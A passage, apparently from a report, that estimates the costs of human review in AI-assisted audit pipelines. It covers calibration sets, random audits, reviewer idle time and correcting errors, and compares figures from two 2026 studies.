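The price of an escalated case doesn't include the human review needed to make the automated verdicts trustworthy. At $5 per review, a calibration set of 500 segments costs $2,500 with one reviewer per segment, or $7,500 with three. The $2,500 set adds $0.25 per segment to an audit of 10,000 segments, but only a quarter of a cent per segment to an audit of a million. The auditor may have to pay for calibration again whenever the model or client changes.

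Random audits continue for as long as the pipeline runs. Reviewing 5% of the segments that the automated tiers clear adds $0.23 per segment (0.93 × 0.05 × $5) and raises the total cost in the TRUST example by 63%. In the fraud data, audits of automated cases made up more than a third of all human work at Deng's 10% audit rate. The audits offset some of that work by allowing more automation.

Keeping queues short also costs money, because reviewers are paid while they wait for cases. With 100 five-minute reviews an hour and a wage of $47 an hour, nine reviewers cost $4.23 per review and twelve cost $5.64. The three extra reviewers raise the cost by a third and cut a case's mean wait from 5.7 minutes to 14 seconds.

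Correcting the wrong verdicts the pipeline releases can cost more than all the reviews. If 5% of the automated verdicts are wrong and each error costs $25 to correct, the expected cost is $1.16 per segment, more than three times the $0.367 spent on review. TRUST sets aside 5% of its fees for disputes and penalties, which is less than 3 cents per segment if the auditors' 70% share is $0.367.

### Estimates from practice

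No published study appears to measure the full cost of a deployed audit pipeline, including reviewers' idle time, random audits and repairs. The closest example is *From Code to Requirements* (2026), which describes a company's use of language models to extract business rules from old software. It reports $1.18 in model fees and about 18 hours of human review at $58 an hour, or $1,044. Human review therefore makes up 99.9% of these two costs. The review time appears to be an allowance of one hour per software service rather than a measured time. The paper's comparison with manual work gives the total as a one-time set-up cost plus $1.18, without listing the $1,044.

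*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) estimates that its pipeline would save 76% of attorneys' hours, because only 23.7% of documents reach them. The documents are synthetic, and the paper leaves a study with real attorneys to future work. The estimate also assumes that escalated documents take no longer to review than others. If these harder documents took twice the average time, the saving would be 53%.
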